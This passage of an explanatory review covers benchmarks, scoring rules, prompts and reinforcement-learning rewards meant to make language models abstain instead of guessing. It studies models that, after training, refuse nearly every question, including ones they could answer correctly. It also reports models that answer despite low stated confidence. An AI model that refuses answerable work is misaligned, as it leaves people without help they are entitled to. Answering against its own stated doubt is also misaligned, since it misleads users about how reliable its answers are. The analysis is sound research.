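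Another objection is that people prefer a chatbot that answers. If customers leave one that often says "I don't know", its developer has a reason to let it guess, whatever the leaderboards measure. On SimpleQA, the consistency check raised the share of declined questions from about 1% to 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 4% to 49% for Grok 4. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed-rubric tests are closer to ordinary use, since users rarely state how sure they want the model to be before it answers.

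Still, people may want an answer that doesn't benefit them. Someone who can't recognise a false birthday may be happy with it until they need the real one. An open rubric also doesn't require a model to abstain often in every setting. The same model could guess freely in a pub quiz and abstain much more in a hospital, provided that someone specifies how serious an error would be.

The consistency check also takes more computation than an ordinary reply, because it requires generating two answers and comparing them. The experiment cost $2,779, or about 1.6 cents for each answer generated, including the checks and grading. That could be a serious expense for a free service with millions of users, but it is trivial compared with the harm from a wrong drug dose. Other methods, such as token probabilities and probes, cost less, and a model trained to decline doesn't need to generate a second answer.

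High penalties magnify mistakes in the answer key, a practical drawback that critics could emphasise more. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions. A model that always gives the true answer has an accuracy of 97%, but at L = 9 it scores only 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70. If the key were wrong on more than 10% of questions, the same model would score below one that never answers. This is a concern for SimpleQA. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* lists wrong labels among the original set's faults, along with repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics, and offers a cleaned version with 1,000 questions.

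### Subtracting points for errors

Some published tests already penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers with each grade, the three main scores are

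accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, sets L = 1 and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly.

These scores can each pick a different winner. The table compares three invented models on 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

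| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 24 | 90% | 37.5% |
| Selective | 45 | 11 | 44 | 45% | 34 | 20% | 19.6% |
| Nearly silent | 2 | 1 | 97 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 33.3% |

The guesser has the highest accuracy, the selective model has the highest net score, and the nearly silent model has the lowest hallucination rate, even though a third of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

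The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose the selective model learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline and still gives the same 11 wrong answers. It now has 75 right, 11 wrong and 14 declined, so its hallucination rate has risen from 20% to 44%. Its net score, which has risen from 34 to 64, describes the change much better.

The net score also has a weakness, because the ranking depends on the penalty, L. The guesser comes first when L is below 0.6, and the selective model comes first when L is between 0.6 and about 4.1. Above that, all three score below zero, so answering nothing would score higher.

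When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth with a score of zero, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. But even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score at launch, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39%, but scored lower because of their hallucination rates of 64% and 81%.

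Jackson and colleagues describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as relatively reliable for its level of knowledge because its hallucination rate was only 26%. Its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. GPT-5 had a slightly better ratio, with about 49 wrong answers for every 39 right ones. Haiku's hallucination rate was low because it often declined to answer, and the answers it did give were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's.

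The prompt also doesn't quite match the scoring rule. At L = 1, a model should give any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt requires confidence but doesn't state the penalty, so a model that takes "confident" to mean 90% will withhold many answers that would have raised its score.

Scores have risen a great deal since the launch. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 by March 2026. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. As of November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but since the new set is harder, the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

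Among real models, too, the three scores now have different leaders. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The formulas imply that Fable is wrong on about 22% of all questions. Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Compared with Fable, Carbon gives 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, which is a worthwhile trade if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a right answer. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can be right on at most about 48% of the questions.

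This progress fits the view that developers respond to what tests measure, but doesn't prove it. The models also know more than they did a year earlier, which would raise their net scores even if they were no better at abstaining. Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain the progress, because net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

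Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This gives a model a good reason to leave a doubtful detail out of an otherwise sound document. However, such a document scores no lower than one with no merit at all, so a model that is unsure whether it can do the task loses no points by trying.

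### Averaging over many penalties

All of these scores depend on a single value of L. BAS, a score for models that state a confidence with each answer, averages over many thresholds instead. At a threshold of t the error penalty is t/(1 − t). An answer with stated confidence s counts as given at every threshold below s and as withheld at every threshold above it. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 have equal weight, the average is

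s points for a right answer

s + ln(1 − s) points for a wrong answer

A right answer earns 1 point at each threshold below s, for an average of s points. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at each of those thresholds, and adding up these losses gives the second formula. A wrong answer loses about 0.19 points at a confidence of 0.5, 1.40 at 0.9, and 3.62 at 0.99. At a confidence of exactly 1, the loss would be infinite, so anyone who uses this formula has to cap the confidence just below 1.

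If a model states confidence s and its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.48 on average if it states 0.8, 0.36 if it states 0.5, and 0.07 if it states 0.99. The score therefore rewards stating confidence accurately and penalises overconfidence more than excessive doubt.

Weighting all thresholds equally still emphasises the high ones. A wrong answer given at a confidence of 0.99 loses 3.62 points, and about 60% of that loss comes from thresholds above 0.9, where one error loses more points than nine right answers earn. A hospital might want that emphasis, but it makes little sense for a trivia app.

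Abstaining is harder to exploit here. A model that states a confidence of 0 for every answer scores 0, which beats a badly overconfident model but not an honest one, whose expected score is positive whenever it has any chance of being right. Other measures of confidence lack this protection. Kalai and colleagues give the example of calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that is always wrong gets a perfect result on this measure if it always states 0% confidence.

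BAS still relies on a model's stated confidence, which may not match its behaviour. For example, a model could state a confidence of 0.6 but answer anyway when the prompt sets the threshold at 0.75. Kalai and colleagues propose checking this directly by giving the model the same questions at several stated thresholds and comparing its right and wrong answers at each. A model that always abstained would score 0 on the penalty scale at every threshold, while one that adjusted well could score above 0 at all of them.

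## Do models answer less often when told that errors cost more?

A developer can state the error penalty in the prompt without changing the model. If the penalty L rises from 1 to 9, the threshold under Chow's rule rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so a model that follows the rule should stop giving answers with a 50% to 90% chance of being right. Its coverage should fall by the share of questions whose answers lie in that range. A model that is 99% sure of every answer should keep answering everything, while one that is 70% sure of every answer should go from answering everything to answering nothing.

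### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework called RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard expert questions). They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and an error lost a stated number of points, and they asked for a numerical confidence. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining ranged from 0.09 to 0.99.

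The models still answered almost every question. A second prompt with instructions to abstain if they were not confident enough made hardly any difference.

To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divide the average score by 1 + L. The result equals coverage × (accuracy on the answered questions − threshold), and a model that never answers gets 0. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, the models scored between −0.52 and −0.86. On GSM8K, nine of the ten models stayed slightly above zero at the same penalties because they made few mistakes. Answering nearly every question was therefore reasonable on GSM8K, and failing to abstain more as the penalty rises is a fault only on questions that the model often gets wrong.

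*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports much the same result for 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and a medical exam, with penalties of 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a model answers every question and gets 10% wrong, a penalty of 100 gives it an average score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points a question.

### Reporting uncertainty and acting on it

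RiskEval measures separately whether a model's stated confidence changes with the penalty and whether its decision to answer or abstain follows from that confidence. The stated confidence hardly changed. RiskEval describes this as a failure to take costs into account in its abstract, but as desirable in its appendix. The appendix is right, because the chance that an answer is correct doesn't depend on the penalty.

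The main problem is how the model decides whether to answer. On GPQA, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.68. The threshold for answering was at least 0.91, so given its stated confidence, it should have abstained on nearly every question. Only 0.5% of its decisions were consistent with that threshold.

Wang and colleagues then worked out what each model would have scored if it had followed its own stated confidence. These are three of the results for HLE at penalties of 10 or more.

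| Model | Score from its own decisions | Score from following its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |

Almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss came from answering despite low stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have kept more than half of its loss even if it had acted on its stated confidence, which averaged 0.85 and was far too high. None of the ten models would have scored above zero on HLE this way. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to use it, which fits GPT-5-nano much better than Gemini.

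On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano would have scored slightly lower if it had used its stated confidence to decide when to answer. Its stated confidence averaged 0.81, but it was right far more often than that.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the failure. Both versions told the model to "provide your best answer", which could discourage it from abstaining, and asked for its confidence only after that.

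### Paying for abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed other parts of the prompt as well as the penalty. They told models that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. They also asked models to state their confidence in each answer and listed five norms, including humility and not making assumptions without evidence.

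The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% |
| "Say 'I don't know' when uncertain" | 29% | 22% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| I-CALM without the payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| I-CALM without the norms | 68% | 42% |
| I-CALM without the stated confidence | 25% | 26% |

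Compared with the plain question, I-CALM removed about 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones per hundred questions. But only 64.5% of the remaining answers were right, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as declining. I-CALM averaged about 0.34 points per question under its announced payoffs, while declining every question would have scored 0.40. The simple "I don't know" prompt would have averaged about 0.45, although Zong and colleagues regard it as too cautious.

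After each abstention, the model was asked for its best guess, to show which answers it had withheld. Under I-CALM, it had withheld 64% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. For this model, an external confidence cut-off worked slightly better than letting the model decide when to abstain.

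Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs. It responded strongly to a larger reward for abstaining but hardly at all to a larger penalty for errors, although both raise the confidence needed to justify answering. Raising the error penalty from 1 to 100 moves that threshold from 0.7 to 0.99, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the share to 28.5%. The model still gave 68% of the answers it had right, even though a correct answer earns only 1 point and abstaining was therefore always the better choice.

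I-CALM also works on other models, though the gains vary. Across five models and three sets of questions, it lowered the share of answers that were wrong in 14 of 15 comparisons with a prompt that only asked for confidence and stated an error penalty, and tied in the other. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on PopQA, the share fell from 44% with the plain question to 32% with I-CALM, and the model answered 71% of the questions. For the small Llama-3-8B, it fell from 68% to 52%. For both models, the norms in the prompt helped more than the payoffs.

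The paper's headline figure is a 28.7% improvement in abstention quality over selection by stated confidence. Abstention quality is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The figure is the average of an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, so most of the improvement comes from Llama, the weakest model.

### Prompts that state the threshold

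In the *Nature* experiment, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9. A model can abstain more and still score below zero. Suppose a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right cuts its answers to 70, of which 55 are right. At L = 9 its total improves from −300 to −80, which is still lower than the zero it would score by abstaining on every question.

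Unlike RiskEval's prompt, the *Nature* prompt gave the threshold as a percentage, as Kalai and colleagues had recommended in their preprint, so the model didn't have to derive it from a penalty. It also offered credit for abstaining, which in the I-CALM tests affected GPT-5 mini much more than a penalty did. The questions required short facts rather than solutions to hard problems.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a confidence threshold instead of points. They told four models to estimate privately the chance that their answer was right, and to give the answer only if that chance was above a stated percentage. Otherwise, the models were to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing adviser. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was often too cautious.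 Even when its confidence was 80%, a threshold of 46% was enough to make it abstain half the time.

Gemma 3 27B barely changed how often it abstained when given the same prompt. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The result for Gemma therefore shows that a prompt can make it change how often it abstains, but not that an ordinary prompt will. The promise of expert advice may also have made abstaining more attractive than simply leaving a question blank would be.

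Their other experiment changed Gemma's activations directly. They measured how its activations differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model ran. Abstention ranged from 7% with the strongest shift towards confidence to 67% with the strongest shift away from it. Internal confidence therefore affects whether this model answers, at least when the prompt urges caution.

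### Where the failure lies

A model might misjudge its accuracy, fail to work out the threshold, or have both figures and not act on them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) distinguishes these possibilities by giving models the missing figures. The study uses the *Nature* prompt on short factual questions. It mainly tests 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training.

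Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, the opposite of what the rule requires. On 40% of the questions, one model's decisions across thresholds were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its accuracy. For example, it would decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one.

Moon then supplied the probability as well. The prompt showed the model its own answer, the chance that it was right (70%, for example) and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and left only the numbers. These models therefore fail at least partly because they don't act on the figures. The test doesn't completely isolate this problem, because some of the models gave their own view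 of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they judged their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

The prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the 12 versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. A reader who saw only the 91% figure might well conclude that the models were following the rule.

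Models also misjudge their own accuracy, which is a separate obstacle. Moon also tested a version in which the models didn't decide when to answer, and the threshold was instead applied to their recalibrated P(True) scores. Coverage then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But at 0.75 the average score was only 0.012 points higher than the score for declining every question. When Moon calibrated on one set of questions and tested on a harder one, the average score was lower than the score for declining every question.

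The experiments compare as follows.

| Experiment | Questions | What the prompt stated | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, science, expert problems | Error penalty | Almost none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Mathematics, medicine, science | Error penalty | Almost none |
| Zong and colleagues | Short facts | Error penalty, reward for abstaining, norms | Large for the reward, almost none for a larger penalty |
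| *Nature* experiment | Short facts | Threshold and reward for abstaining | An increase, but too small |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Multiple-choice facts | Threshold | An increase, too large for GPT-4o |
| Moon | Short facts | Threshold and reward for abstaining | Almost none |

Moon and the *Nature* experiment used the same kind of prompt and question, so the difference between their results probably comes from the models. GPT-5 mini was tested in both RiskEval and I-CALM, on very different questions, and larger penalties did not make it abstain more in either. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. That seems too strong, because a reward for abstaining or a single line about the reply format can substantially change how often a model answers. Still, the prompts mostly fail to make models abstain more as the penalty grows.

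Calculating the threshold is unlikely to be the main difficulty. A model that can solve graduate science problems can calculate 9/10, and the models Moon tested failed even when given the threshold. But models may not do the calculation unless asked. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions under four payoff schemes. According to Moon's summary, frontier models chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected scores.

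For the stronger models, the best evidence is RiskEval's recalculated scores, which suggest that models are overconfident and also fail to act on the doubts they state, in proportions that vary by model. No published experiment seems to have repeated these tests on the leading models of late 2026. Moon's study dates from November 2026, but its largest models have 32 billion parameters. The recent rise in AA-Omniscience scores doesn't show whether the leading models respond to stated penalties, because that test's prompt never states one.

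## Can training with error penalties teach a model when to abstain?

A developer can build an error penalty into training through reinforcement learning instead of stating it in the prompt. The model writes several answers to a question. A program or a second language model scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The usual method in this field, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the average score for its group of answers from its own score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A further term pulls the model towards its starting version to limit how far training changes it.

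### Three-way rewards

Much of this training uses binary grading, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is higher than the 0 for abstaining when p is above 0.5, the threshold that Chow's rule gives for L = 1.

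Suppose the model writes eight responses, of which two are right, three are wrong and three are abstentions. The average reward is −0.125, and the advantages are +1.44 for a right answer, +0.16 for an abstention and −1.12 for an error. Training makes the right answer much more likely, abstentions slightly more likely and errors less likely.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models this way on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on other questions from the same set. KARL is their own method, described below.

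| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| TruthRL rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

At L = 1, the model trained with the TruthRL rewards scored 23 points per hundred questions, compared with 13 for the one trained with the binary reward and −17 without training. But it gave 21 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the model trained with the binary reward. After training with the TruthRL rewards, Qwen2.5-7B declined far more often, on 83% of the questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 23% to 12%.

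### Raising the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for errors. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the options. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, is above (1 + r)/2.

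| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches Chow's rule, since even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. At 0.3, Granite answered no questions, while Qwen still answered more than half and got about five in six of those right. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

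Granite abstained on every question, which was close to the best it could do under that reward. Always abstaining earns 0.30 per question, and answering selectively, as it did in the row above, would have earned about 0.32.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training did not teach Granite to abstain. The untrained model said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, which is the better result at every error penalty where either version scores higher than it would by abstaining on every problem. Jha and colleagues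 still count the abstaining version as a success because it made half as many errors as the untrained model.

### Full marks for "I don't know"

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler reward. A second model compares the whole reply with web pages retrieved for the question. The reply earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the pages and 0 otherwise. A reply of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer.

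If only the reward mattered, the model would do best by declining everything. Chen and colleagues rely on the pull towards the starting model to prevent this, because the smallest change that avoids errors is to keep the answers that are usually right and replace the others. When they weakened the pull too much, the model avoided errors by writing very short replies that said little.

With a suitable pull, Qwen3-8B's errors on PopQA fell from 71% of questions to 27%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, its errors fell from 50% to 28% and its right answers from about 49% to 44%. The training used ordinary chatbot requests, so the model had not practised on either test.

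### How training collapses into silence

Gao and colleagues describe an "abstention trap" in three-way rewards. Early in training, most answers to a hard question are wrong. In a group of eight responses with seven errors and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each error −0.38. These advantages are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between the two rewards. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has found many right answers. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer change the model.

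Gao and colleagues tried the TruthRL rewards with 64, 128 and 256 questions per training step. Accuracy dropped early in all three runs, and with 64 questions the model soon abstained on every question.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive the collapse mathematically and explain why the pull towards the starting model doesn't stop it. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question. Training changes P through a number v, where P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The push on v is

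P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The expected score from answering is m = p(1 + L) − L, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the pull. The reward and the pull are both multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.001, so both have almost no effect on a model that has nearly stopped answering.

This does harm because a model uses the same parameters for all questions. If each question had its own v, training would raise it where answering has a positive expected score and lower it where the expected score is negative, and the model would end up close to Chow's rule. Suppose instead that a model with shared parameters gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with L = 4.5. The expected score for answering is 0.45 on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones. A shared adjustment follows the average,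 −1.475, so the answer rate falls on both kinds. In a simulation with these figures, the trained model answered no questions, even when its internal signal separated the two kinds well. The best policy would have answered 47% of them.

Meanwhile, average reward rises from a negative value towards zero. A developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady improvement while the model starts abstaining on questions it could have answered.

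The derivation requires that answering every question scores worse than answering none, which means the model's overall accuracy must be below the threshold. Jha's results fit this condition closely. Granite's accuracy without an abstention option was 46.8%, and its abstention rate jumped when the threshold rose from 0.375 to 0.5. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, above the highest threshold of 0.65, and the model never collapsed. Che and colleagues infer from the mostly negative scores at the launch of AA-Omniscience that many stronger models would also meet the condition on difficult material.

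Che and colleagues also tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They forced its first token to be either "answer" or "refuse", so they could directly measure the probability that it would answer. On 500 new questions that the model could answer well, the median probability fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they made the model answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

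A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as quickly, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the easy ones. So the collapse is not always permanent, but few developers would keep training for that long with almost no answers from the model.

Group normalisation causes a further problem. When a model rarely answers, a group of eight contains at most one answer. If that answer is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect and the threshold is effectively 0.5. Che and colleagues prove that a common technique, discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, still leads to the same collapse for the same number of sampled answers.

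The experiments used only short questions and models from one family, and Che and colleagues built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test models that decline in free text. TruthRL's reported successes are compatible with the theory, because it uses L = 1, which the normalisation problem does not affect, and its training questions may have been easy enough to avoid the collapse.

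### Rewards that depend on the question

One group of remedies varies the reward for abstaining by question. If any of the sampled answers to a question is right, KARL treats the question as solvable and gives +1 to right answers and −1 to both errors and abstentions. Otherwise, an abstention earns +1 and an error −1. To keep the model out of the trap, Gao and colleagues first train it with a plain binary reward on half of the questions, then apply the KARL reward to all of them. When they used the binary reward on all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage did not restore abstention.

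KARL treats a question as solvable if the model answers it correctly at least once in eight attempts, and then penalises abstaining as much as a wrong answer. Even a model with only a 20% chance of being right on each attempt has an 83% chance of passing this test. This lenient test probably explains why the KARL-trained model in the first table gives more right answers than the one trained with TruthRL rewards, but also more wrong ones. KARL's result is better when L is below 1.5 and worse when L is above 1.5.

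*TIAR* keeps TruthRL's rewards but adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts in the group. With one right answer and five errors, abstentions get an extra 0.67. The adjustment changes sign at p = 0.5, so it encourages abstention more strongly below that threshold and discourages it more strongly above. It therefore reinforces the same fixed threshold that the paper presents as a flaw on the grounds that questions differ in difficulty. Chow's rule already accounts for difficulty through the chance of being right.

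The gains are small. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, TIAR would win on at least 17 of them 36% of the time. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best combined measure of recall and precision in five of six categories, but in the main table it comes first outright in only one category with Llama-3.1-8B and in two with Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single training run.

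Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, designed AWA-RL for search agents, which look for evidence over several steps before they answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining should make the agent decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Instead, an agent trained from scratch with this reward declined 99.9% of the questions. The same training with no reward for abstaining eventually reached 49% accuracy, so the agent that declined presumably learned to abstain before it learned to search. When the researchers began by training the agent on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model, fixed rewards no longer caused it to decline almost every question.

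AWA-RL estimates in advance how often the model gets each question right and sets the reward for abstaining at

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. It also lowers this reward when the model declines more often than expected, and raises it when the model declines too rarely. Leaving that correction aside, γ = 1 gives a threshold of 0.5 and γ = 0.2 one of about 0.25.

With γ = 0.2, the agent that had started from worked examples got 53% right and 28% wrong, compared with 55% and 44% when abstaining earned nothing. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced 49% right and 27% wrong, so adjusting the reward gave about four more right answers per hundred questions at nearly the same error rate. At stricter settings, the two approaches gave similar trade-offs. The clearest advantage of the adjusted reward is that it also prevented the collapse in agents trained from scratch.

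### Rewarding the stated confidence

Another way to avoid the trap is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence as well. The developer applies a cut-off afterwards. Damani and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2025 under the name RLCR. If the model states confidence s, it earns

1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer

−s² for a wrong answer

A right answer given with a stated confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, it averages +0.09 when it states 0.3 and −0.27 when it states 0.9. When the model states its true probability of being right, p, its average score is p², so it also gains by becoming more accurate.

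The reward must include points for being right. If it scored only the stated confidence, a model with a 30% chance of success could do better by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues show that the points for correctness must outweigh the confidence score to rule this out in every case. RLCR gives the two equal weight, so the model has no incentive to improve on questions where it is always wrong and states a confidence of 0.

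Che and colleagues' own fix gives correctness twice the weight. Training no longer includes a choice between answering and abstaining, so the factor P(1 − P) disappears. With this fix, training on the mixture that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering raised the model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in one run. However, the researchers measured confidence with a probe on the model's activations, so they have not shown that this training can teach a model to state its confidence in words.

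*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces RLSR, which trains a model on the area under the risk-coverage curve. This targets the ranking of answers directly, which rewards for accurate confidence don't do. RLSR pools the answers to several questions, ranks them by stated confidence and gives higher-ranked answers more weight. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. A right answer earns its weight and a wrong one loses it, so the penalty for an error is about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident. Only the order matters, so a model gains nothing by understating every confidence by the same amount.

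With RLSR, a model can also learn from a question when every sampled answer is right, because the rewards still vary with confidence. Luo and colleagues report that RLSR gives a better trade-off between risk and coverage than RLCR or a binary reward, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

### Better answers or better abstention?

Rewards for right answers also teach a model to answer better, which can look like better abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing a trained model with the original at the same coverage. Suppose the original model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong. Using a confidence score to withhold 400 answers, 336 of them wrong, leaves 164 errors among 600 answers, an error rate of 27.3%. If a trained model is no better at choosing which questions to decline but corrects 30 of the remaining errors, its error rate is 22.3%.

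These invented figures are close to the averages for TruthRL, whose better answers lowered its risk by 5.1 percentage points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prefer to train only for accuracy and add a separate score. This approach only narrowly beat TruthRL, but it beat two other forms of abstention training by 8.1 and 9.4 points. In 81 of 90 comparisons, accuracy training led to lower risk than using the same kind of selection on the original model.

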